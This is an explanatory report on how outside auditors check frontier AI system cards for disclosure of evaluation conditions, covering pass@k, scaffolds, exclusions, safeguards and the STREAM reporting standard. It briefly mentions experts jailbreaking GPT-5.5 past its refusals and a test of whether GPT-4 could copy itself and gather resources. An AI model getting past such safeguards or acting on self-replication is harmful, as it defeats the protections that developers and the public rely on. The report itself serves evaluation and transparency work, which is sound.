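# Audits of Frontier AI System Cards: Do Developers Report How Their Evaluations Were Run?

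## What are system cards, and what have developers promised to report in them?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it put in place. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while other developers use "model card" or "model report". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) treats the three names as interchangeable. The card is usually the fullest public account of the tests behind a release. Some of those tests are dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Outside researchers have begun to audit the cards, checking whether a developer has disclosed enough about each test for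 a reader to interpret the score.

### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of a shorter form, the model card. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a record of one or two pages. (They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so it is often dated 2019.) They were mainly concerned about bias, because commercial face-recognition systems had made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and these errors were discovered only once the systems were in use. Their template had nine sections, from intended use to ethical considerations, and focused on error rates for separate groups of people. One of the two worked examples, a program that detects smiles in photographs, was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled people in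 other groups as smiling.

Mitchell and colleagues also asked developers to explain how they had calculated each measurement, giving "average of 5 runs" as an example, and how they had prepared the test data, including any filtering, such as dropping images without faces. They acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise the form enough to prevent misleading results. They suggested third-party auditing, among other measures, to complement the cards.

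The word "system" in "system card" came from Meta. A model card describes one model, while a product such as Instagram's feed combines several models with ordinary software and human decisions. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta gave the example of an image classifier, which may do one job in a tool that flags harmful posts and another in a tool that recommends posts. The accompanying paper by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use people's data. Meta's pilot card explained to Instagram users why they saw particular posts, and did not cover weapons or cyberattacks.

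OpenAI used the same name for a document with different content, its *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023. In a footnote, OpenAI credits both earlier forms and explains that the "system" includes usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test the model in areas such as disinformation, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet do so. The company also warned that it had cherry-picked the card's examples to illustrate particular dangers.

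The documents grew out of a template for a different kind of model. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for a new reporting format, notes that the original model card has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Developers kept citing the Mitchell paper, but each adapted it differently. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared several early examples in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta had broken down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, but described the data for Llama 2 only in general terms. OpenAI had declined to give GPT-4's size or training method. The agency complained that readers could not compare such documents, or tell whether a gap reflected a decision to withhold information or a fact about the system.

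### The forms in use in 2026

Anthropic puts most of its evidence about a model into one long document, the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 runs to more than 140 pages and covers catastrophic risks, cyber abilities, resistance to misuse, the model's own conduct, its possible welfare and its scores on ordinary benchmarks. The company also publishes separate Risk Reports on the overall danger from all its models, and uses the card to explain how a new model changes that assessment. A card does not always cover one generally available product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that the company offered only to selected partners, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that it released in two configurations with different safeguards.

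OpenAI now publishes its card as a web page, with a shorter safety overview that links to it. Google DeepMind splits the material between a brief model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Meta's equivalent is a preparedness report. An auditor who read only Google's model card would miss what is in the separate report, so anyone comparing companies first has to decide which documents to count.

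Developers revise system cards after publication, so an audit also has to start by giving the date of the version it examines. Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had constructed after training the model. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task, from "max effort" to "high effort". That setting controls how much work the model puts into a task. A reader trying to reproduce the result from the original card would have used the wrong one.

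### Evaluation conditions

The effort setting is an example of an evaluation condition, which is any choice by the tester that can change a test's result. There are many, but four kinds come up repeatedly in audits of system cards.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the prompts, tools and control code around a model that let it act as an agent. If a tester asks a model to repair a faulty program, a model with a bare scaffold reads the code and writes an answer, while one with a richer scaffold can also run the program, read the error message and try a different repair. The same model may therefore score differently with different scaffolds. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card includes an appendix on the harness for one set of software tasks.

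Then there is the number of attempts, where an attempt is one complete run at a task. Testers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a task one time in five has a pass@1 of 20%. If it gets ten attempts and any success counts, the figure is about 89%. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs to know the number of attempts to tell a weak model with many tries from a strong model with one. Reporting the best score from several versions of a model has a similar effect. For its automated biological tests of Sonnet 5, Anthropic ran several snapshots from different points in training and reported the highest score on each test, saying it wanted to estimate the model's ceiling.

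Exclusions are tasks, runs or whole tests that a developer leaves out of a reported result. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks will not run on the developer's computers, and the model solves 45 of the other 90. The developer can report 45% by counting the ten as failures, or 50% by leaving them out. Developers can also skip whole tests. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions on chemical or biological weapons, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model. It also ran no uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a harmful task. Anthropic disclosed both decisions and explained that more capable models already existed.

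Finally, a tester has to decide which safeguards to leave on. A model that refuses every question about growing a dangerous virus will score zero on a virology test, even if it could have answered correctly. Developers therefore sometimes test a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2023 between "GPT-4-early", which had minimal safety measures, and "GPT-4-launch", the version it released. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic tests the final model with safeguards on by default and notes exceptions, such as using the helpful-only version in its biological tests. Neither setting suits every test, because testing with safeguards off measures what the model could do if someone got past them, while leaving them on measures what an ordinary user would encounter.

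Scaffolds and attempts are both part of elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation produces a low score, which in a dangerous capability evaluation looks like evidence of safety. Readers therefore have a particular reason to want these details when a developer argues that its model is safe.

### What an audit can check

An audit of a system card is an outsider's structured check of what the document discloses. For each reported test, the auditor uses a checklist to record whether the developer has given the required details, such as the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the number of runs. The result is usually a completeness score, the share of those details that the developer disclosed. This score does not measure the quality of the tests, so a developer can score well by describing a poor test thoroughly. The auditor also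 does not run the model, so they generally cannot verify a developer's statement that it made ten attempts.

An example from Reed and colleagues shows why auditing a developer's report can't fully replace testing the model. OpenAI's report on o3 included the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory problems. OpenAI stated that it had used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues could establish from OpenAI's report which format it had used and that it had not explained how the choice might affect the result, but the test had to be run again to show that o3 was better at virology than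 o1.

### The White House commitments

Developers' earliest public promises about what they would report were voluntary commitments negotiated with the US government. Seven companies signed in July 2023 (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023), eight more signed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed later (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Nine of these sixteen companies also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024.

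| Commitments | Date | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| White House | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| White House | July 2024 | Apple |
| Seoul (already White House signatories) | May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
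| Seoul (new signatories) | May 2024 | G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

In the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, important limitations in performance, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Under the first commitment, companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports. This is the closest the text comes to a promise about how tests are run. A description of those procedures could well include the scaffold and the number of attempts, but the text does not require either.

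The reporting promise has considerable limits. Companies need to report on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and no one else is assigned to judge what is responsible. The July commitments also cover only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples, so a company owed no report on a new model that fell slightly short of a rival's best. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model. On paper, Cohere and IBM therefore took on a wider duty than Google and OpenAI. Both versions apply only to public releases, so companies need not report on models they keep for internal use.

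### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed initially, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The total later rose to 20 companies, including Nvidia, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

The main document the companies promised to publish was a safety framework, due by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A framework is a standing policy that defines the risks a company would consider intolerable and describes what it will do if a model comes close to them. A system card reports what the company found when it tested a particular model, and the Seoul text is much less specific about reporting those results.

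In the preamble to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in full, the companies affirm a list of current best practices that includes reporting publicly on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. This wording closely follows the heading of the White House's sixth commitment, but the preamble omits the paragraph beneath that heading, which lists what a report should contain. In clause VII, the companies promise to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the preceding clauses. Because clause I covers risk assessment, including before deployment, the two clauses together imply some disclosure about testing, but they don't specify how much. In clause VIII, the companies also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

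Clause VII has two exceptions. A company may hold back information that would increase risk, and it may hold back sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. The commercial exception, which the White House reporting clause lacks, could plausibly cover a scaffold that a company has spent months building. Under the clause, companies should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, starts from these provisions to ask who should learn what while a model is still in development. The provisions also matter for audits, because a government may already have a detail that is missing from a public card.

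The Seoul commitments are somewhat wider in scope than the July 2023 text because a model counts as "frontier" if it matches the most advanced models, even if it doesn't surpass them.

Neither set of commitments requires a company to report its scaffold, number of attempts or exclusions. They come closest to requiring such detail on safeguards. Under clause I of the Seoul text, risk assessments should consider how well a company's mitigations work, but a company can do this without telling readers whether the mitigations were on during a given test. The White House text mentions tool use as a risk for red teams to examine. Mitchell and colleagues were stricter in 2018, when they asked the makers of smile detectors to explain their averages and discarded images.

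A value of *k* would be out of place in a summit declaration, but the signatories left room for more detail by agreeing in clause V to "take into account emerging best practice" and international standards on risk assessment. A widely accepted reporting standard could therefore supply some of the detail that the Seoul promise lacks.

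## Why does a test score mean little without the conditions of the test?

The details that the Seoul and White House texts leave unspecified can change a score more than a new version of the model does. Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, once ran the same model on the same research tasks, and the gap between their scores was ten times the gap between Anthropic's own scores for that model and its successor. Readers can correct for some conditions with simple arithmetic if the developer reports the numbers, but nobody can work out the effect of others, especially the scaffold, without running the test again.

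### Attempts

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, needs the model's true success rate *p*, which the tester doesn't know. They run the model *n* times on a task, count *c* successes, and have to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The obvious method is to put *c*/*n* in place of *p*, but for *k* above 1 this gives too low a figure on average. The curve flattens as *p* rises, so an unlucky set of runs pulls the estimate down further than a lucky set pushes it up. The usual estimator avoids the problem by imagining that someone draws *k* of the *n* runs at random and asking how often the draw would contain a success:

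pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* runs drawn were failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports pass@12 for a cyber test made up of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system or program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times. Suppose the model solved a challenge in only one of those runs. Its pass@1 would be 1/16, or 6.25%. Of the 1,820 ways to choose 12 of the 16 runs, 455 leave out the successful one, so its pass@12 would be 1 − 455/1,820, or 75%. A few more successes would bring pass@12 close to 100%.

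| Successes in 16 runs | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% |

At *k* = 12, a model that fails four times out of five therefore scores almost as high as one that never fails. The estimate for any single challenge is also very rough, since one success in 16 runs is compatible with a true success rate between about 0.2% and 30% (a 95% confidence interval). Averaging over many challenges reduces that noise. OpenAI's wording is also unclear, as it says it recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If that means it picked the best 12 of the 16 runs, a single success would count as 100%, and the estimator above wouldn't apply.

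Readers generally can't convert a benchmark's pass@1 into its pass@k either. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which OpenAI summarises in the same card, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% at pass@1 on expert-level cyber tasks and 90.5% at pass@5. If every task had been equally hard, a pass@1 of 66.7% would have implied a pass@5 of 99.6%. The real figure is lower because tasks vary in difficulty, and extra attempts add little on those a model almost always or almost never solves. The choice of *k* also affected the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model the institute had tested, but the second-highest pass@1.

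OpenAI counted successes more strictly on one test in the same card than on another. On CVE-Bench, a set of known flaws in web applications, it reported pass@1 averaged over three runs, reasoning that defenders may notice an attacker who has to try repeatedly. On its cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to break into from end to end, a scenario counted as a pass if any of 16 trials succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios by this rule, but the published table doesn't show how many trials succeeded in each. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass such a scenario about four times in five. Luck could therefore plausibly explain why GPT-5.3-Codex passed a scenario called Firewall Evasion and its successor, GPT-5.4, failed it.

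The number of runs also matters in outside tests. According to the card, GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step simulated corporate attack in one of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives the institute's figure as two in ten. The cause of the difference is unclear, but with only ten attempts, one more success raises the rate from 10% to 20%.

The right *k* depends on the consequences of failure. A high *k* suits someone who can recognise a working result and keep retrying until their resources run out, while pass@1 is closer to the situation of someone whose failed attempt triggers an alarm or ruins weeks of laboratory work. Anthropic once planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, because it reasoned that a developer could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. According to AI Lab Watch's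 *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 critique, Anthropic and OpenAI were by then giving models only one attempt on such tasks.

Google DeepMind's recalculation of a RE-Bench score shows how much test conditions can matter. RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, consists of seven machine-learning research tasks. Each task has a numerical score rather than a pass or fail, so giving a model several attempts means keeping its best score. If five runs score 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, their average is 0.16 and their best is 0.6. AI Lab Watch reports that DeepMind first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of about 0.15, then recalculated the same model's score to allow for multiple attempts and arrived at about 0.72. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the corrected figure as 0.73 and notes that Google had recalculated it "using METR's methodology".

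Google corrected the table and the chart, but in the accompanying text it still put the model's average at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, and still cited the model's "poor median performance" to argue that it couldn't substantially speed up AI research. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's later technical report, put the model's best runs at between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions. Both descriptions can be true of the same set of runs. The report also explained that Google's early-warning threshold was a specific average score over all the challenges. Readers can't tell how close the model came to that threshold unless they know whether the average is of typical runs or the best ones.

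Even a metric's name can mislead. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long software and research tasks, defines "Pass@2" as the share of tasks a model passes within two rounds of feedback from a simulated user, who points out which criteria the work has failed. GPT-5.2's score rose from 28.1% to 53.1% with the second round. This metric measures how well a model responds to correction, whereas the formula above assumes fresh attempts with no help in between.

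### Scaffolds and elicitation

According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a scaffold assembles the text the model sees during a run, carries out its tool calls, handles errors, shortens the history when it grows too long, and determines when to retry or stop. At each step, the model has access only to the history that the scaffold includes in its input. If the scaffold cuts an error message while shortening the history, the model can't respond to that error, however capable it is.

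An older case suggests that weak elicitation can lower a score considerably. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on a subset of RE-Bench. METR had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. Anthropic cautioned that the two sets of scores weren't directly comparable. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, which seems likely but isn't established. Differences in time limits, attempts or computing equipment might account for part of the gap, but readers can't tell how much without a description of both set-ups.

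The other case concerns Meta's cyber tests. AI Lab Watch also reports that when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta had treated the low scores as evidence of safety, and the site criticizes it for this because the rerun removed that evidence. The site doesn't think the model was dangerous.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that newer models depend on the software around them, or scaffold, no less than those older models did, at least for long tasks. Zhang and colleagues collected public leaderboard results in which only the scaffold differed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models using the standard scaffold.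 On the related SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% with a public scaffold and 72–75% with the one built by its developer, xAI.

Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing the same models on ten scenarios with three scaffolds. One was their own, and the other two were Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent-building kits.

| Model | Li and colleagues' scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
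|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |

GPT-5.2 comes first in two columns and trails Claude Opus 4.5 by almost 18 points in the other. Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changes between columns. Ten scenarios are too few to put much weight on any one number, but the uneven pattern makes it hard to correct for the scaffold. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't work, because a scaffold that helps one model a great deal may do nothing for another.

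A score is hard to use without a named scaffold, because the scaffold probably matters about as much as the model. The better-controlled evidence comes from Claw-SWE-Bench, which kept the prompt, budget, workspace and grading the same. According to the summary of its results in *Doc2Harness* (2026), changing the scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. Their leaderboard figures don't quite establish this, because leading models tend to be close together anyway and Claude Code is a product that Anthropic builds for its own models.

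A scaffold can also do so much of a task that the score no longer measures the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found this in ComtradeBench, a data-collection benchmark. Its standard scaffold automatically retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. When the researchers gave those jobs to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. The researchers also tested four scaffolds on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The choice of scaffold shifted one model's score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking, but with 15 tasks per combination, those differences weren't statistically significant.

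Scores copied from another developer's report may come from a test run under different conditions. Google took its rivals' scores on SWE-bench Verified from the rivals' own reports and noted that the scaffolds differed. Google's scaffold drew several attempts and used the model's judgement to rescore them, although the card describes Gemini's scores as pass@1 unless otherwise indicated. A scaffold can therefore include multiple attempts that a reader who looks only at *k* will miss. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two of nine benchmarks had results for four or more of its nine chosen models with the same scaffold.

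Elicitation also includes how much computation the tester allows. The UK institute gave GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt on its shorter cyber tasks and 100 million on its cyber ranges. OpenAI reports that performance was still improving at those limits, so the published scores are lower bounds on what the model could do with a larger budget. However, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times and found that a higher reasoning setting reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. A developer who uses only the maximum settings may therefore miss the model's best performance, which is a reason to report the settings they tried as well as the ones they chose.

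### Exclusions

Suppose a model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. If the developer drops 20 tasks, of which the model solved five, the score rises from 60% to about 69% (55 of 80), even though the model's answers have not changed. If the developer instead drops 20 tasks that the model solved, the score falls to 50% (40 of 80).

Readers can calculate limits on the full result only if they know how many tasks are missing. If a model solved 55 of 80 tasks and another 20 were never run, its score on all 100 would be between 55%, had it failed every missing task, and 75%, had it solved them all.

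Google disclosed its exclusions for Gemini 2.5 Pro in enough detail to attempt this. Google left out two of RE-Bench's seven tasks, one on fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions and one on building a scaffold for programming problems in Rust. Both need internet access, which Google doesn't allow in these tests for security reasons. That is a sensible precaution, but it removes more than a quarter of the benchmark. If the 0.73 is a plain average over the other five tasks, scores of 0 on both missing ones would have brought it down to 0.52, and scores of 1 would have raised it to 0.81. (These aren't strict limits, because a model can beat the reference solution and score above 1.)

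Google explains in a footnote to the same card that it removed five tasks from an easier set of hacking challenges for the same reason, reducing the total from 81 to 76. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of the 76, or 99%. Counting the five as failures would give 93%. The exclusion makes little difference to the conclusion, since the model solved nearly all the tasks either way, but a reader comparing this score with an older Gemini model's needs to know that the total changed.

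OpenAI likewise reported running only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges for GPT-5.5, citing infrastructure problems. Depending on the results of the other six, the full score could have fallen anywhere within a 15-point range. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't name those six, so readers can't check whether they were unusually hard. OpenAI also skipped the capture-the-flag test for GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that runs the same model with extra computation in parallel, because GPT-5.5 had already saturated it. Omitting a test that a model is bound to pass does little harm to a safety argument, since the result would only have confirmed high ability.

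### Safeguards

The way a tester counts refusals can change a capability score considerably. Suppose a model faces 100 questions about laboratory work, answers 60 correctly and 15 wrongly, and refuses 25. It scores 60% if refusals count as failures, 80% if the tester drops them, and 85% if the tester counts them as correct. On one multiple-choice biology test, OpenAI reported the original scores for GPT-5.5 alongside upper limits that counted all refusals and partial answers as successes. The choice can matter when a result is close to a threshold. The expert baseline on that test was 80%. GPT-5.5 fell below it once OpenAI had excluded refusals, and GPT-5.5 Pro was just above it at 81.67%.

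Adjusting for refusals works less well on long tasks, where a model may refuse at the third step and never reach the next twenty. Switching off a developer's content filters doesn't solve this, because refusals learned in training remain. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters disabled, but the model still refused so often on one set of biology tasks that it limited SecureBio's analysis.

To test a model on tasks it would normally refuse, testers need a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse. A user may find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals, or someone may steal the model and train the refusals away. The developer needs to know how much harm would then be possible in order to decide how strong the safeguards must be. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a launch version and a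 second version with reduced refusals. In part of its cyber testing, the American centre worked mainly with the launch version and switched to the other when it met a refusal. A model with reduced refusals may still refuse some tasks, so a report should make clear which kind of model the testers had. Training a model not to refuse may also change it in other ways, so a helpful-only score is a close but inexact estimate of the released model's underlying ability.

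A test of the safeguards themselves needs the opposite set-up, with the deployed model and everything that surrounds it. In OpenAI's biological testing of GPT-5.5, persistent experts were able to jailbreak the model, so a test of the model alone would have recorded a failure. But a separate classifier, a program that monitors for dangerous content, identified the important cases, and OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked the severe jailbreaks that testers had found and verified. That result applies only to those jailbreaks and that configuration. SecureBio, which didn't systematically test resistance to jailbreaking, remained unsure whether a highly motivated user could get past the safeguards. The versions it examined also differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and it planned to repeat its tests on the deployed model.

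## What must a report contain to count as complete?

To check a card for details like these, an auditor needs a list of what it should contain and a rule for scoring it. The most detailed list for dangerous capability evaluations is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. Developers can use it as a template, and auditors can use it as a marking scheme.

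### How STREAM works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories:

- **Threat relevance** (3 criteria): which danger the test bears on, and what score would cause concern.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring** (9): the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or another model graded the answers.
- **Model elicitation** (3): the version tested, its safeguards, and the effort made to bring out its ability.
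- **Model performance** (3): the scores, their uncertainty, and the results under other conditions.
- **Baseline performance** (5): how human experts did, or what other comparison the developer used.
- **Results interpretation** (5): what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long its staff had to consider the results before release.

Several criteria are alternatives, so they never all apply to the same test. For example, a report on a multiple-choice test doesn't need to describe graders. Twenty criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline.

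Each criterion has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. A report satisfies the criterion, and earns one point, if it contains everything in the minimum part and all or most of the full-credit part. A report that contains only the minimum partially satisfies the criterion and earns half a point. If any of the minimum is missing, the report generally earns nothing, no matter how much of the full-credit part it contains. McCaslin and colleagues don't think a report gives outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests unless it satisfies every criterion.

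Auditors apply the standard to a single document. If a benchmark's designers have published human scores but the developer doesn't repeat them in its report, the developer gets no credit for them. Google could therefore lose points for putting details in its separate framework report instead of its model card.

All criteria carry the same weight, so a total score is a poor guide to evaluation conditions. On the multiple-choice test with 20 applicable criteria, a developer could disclose nothing about the model version, safeguards or elicitation and still score 17 out of 20, or 85%. The separate scores for elicitation and performance are a better guide to how the test was run.

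### What STREAM requires on elicitation and performance

The six criteria in these two categories cover most of the conditions that can change a score.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which tested versions, if any, were identical to the released one, and which had reduced safeguards | Clear labels for each test; an estimate of the difference in ability if the released version did not take the test |
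| Active safeguards | A list of safeguards, and whether testers tried to bypass them or used a version without them | Which safeguards each version had, how hard testers tried to bypass them, and how far refusals affected the results |
| Elicitation | How testers prompted the model and sampled its answers (such as pass@1 or best of five), and whether they used tools, a scaffold or fine-tuning | Descriptions of the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning; limits on time or tokens; settings such as temperature, which controls randomness |
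| Summary statistics | The most suitable statistic, in text or a graph | A clearly labelled number, and a reason for the choice if it isn't an average |
| Uncertainty and runs | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs, and a clearly labelled figure for the uncertainty |
| Alternative conditions | Whether testers also tried major variations, and what happened | Whether the report includes the highest score under any condition, and whether testers checked for test questions in the training data |

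The number of attempts falls under two criteria, elicitation and uncertainty. A developer must disclose the *k* in pass@k to meet the minimum for elicitation. The number of runs behind the estimate is required only for full credit on uncertainty. A developer who shows error bars without the number of runs gets half a point on uncertainty, and one who writes "we ran the test ten times" without a confidence interval gets zero.

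Read literally, the "all or most" rule also lets a developer earn the full point for elicitation by saying that it used a scaffold, without ever describing it. Elicitation has at least five full-credit elements, and the scaffold description is only one of them. The body of the standard is stricter than the detailed checklist at the back, because it requires a scaffold description even at the minimum level when the test involves an agent. Two auditors could therefore score the same report differently if one used the body and the other used the checklist.

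The question about the highest score helps guard against selective reporting. If a developer tried five scaffolds and published the result from the third, it would have to disclose whether another had scored higher.

STREAM covers some exclusions but not others. A developer has to state how many questions the model faced. If the developer used only part of a test, it also has to give the full number of questions and say how it chose the subset. It should also explain how it handled questions with ambiguous answers. OpenAI's note on the CVE-Bench challenges it couldn't run would probably meet these criteria. But no criterion covers runs that crashed or that the tester discarded. Leaving a test out of the report altogether doesn't affect the score, because auditors grade only the tests that appear there.

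Some elements apply only if a particular thing happened, such as the model refusing questions. If a developer doesn't mention refusals, an auditor can't tell whether there were none or the developer left them out. McCaslin and colleagues accept that outsiders often won't be able to detect such omissions, and that they may not affect the score.

### Audit Cards

In April 2025, four months before STREAM, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template that pays more attention to the people doing the testing. They use "audit" to mean a formal evaluation of the model itself. Drawing on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts, they settled on six types of information:

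- **Auditor identity:** the testers' expertise and background.
- **Evaluation scope:** what they tested, for what purpose, and what would make the findings out of date.
- **Methodology:** how they set up the test and interpreted the scores.
- **Resource access:** what access they had to the model, with or without safeguards, and how much computation, time and money.
- **Process integrity:** who chose them and who paid them.
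- **Review mechanisms:** who checked the work, and how outsiders can get errors corrected.

Testers should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. When Staufer and colleagues scored reports, they gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. As with STREAM, the scores measure how much testers disclose, not whether they followed good practice, so a tester who explains why nobody reviewed the work can earn a 2 for review. Graders need more judgement to tell "minimal" from "comprehensive" than to apply STREAM's itemised lists. For details of method, the template refers testers to specialist guidance on the kind of test they are running.

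| Condition | STREAM | Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Well: whether there was one, with a description for full credit | Thinly: part of the general account of scope and set-up |
| Attempts | Well: sampling method at the minimum level, number of runs for full credit | Barely: computing and time budgets, with the rest left to specialist guidance |
| Exclusions | Partly: missing questions, but not failed runs or omitted tests | Thinly: through the general statements on scope and limitations |
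| Safeguards | Well: which were active, and attempts to bypass them | Partly: whether testers had access with or without them |

STREAM is clearly the better tool for the four conditions. Audit Cards are more useful for judging whether to trust the tester, which STREAM mostly does not cover.

### Cyber and agent tests

STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or human uplift studies. They expected an extension to cybersecurity to be fairly straightforward, but none seems to have appeared by late 2026, so an auditor who applies STREAM to a cyber test has to adapt it. Some criteria mention agents, but the standard has nothing designed for a cyber range, where an agent may work for hours and the tester has to decide what counts as a failed run.

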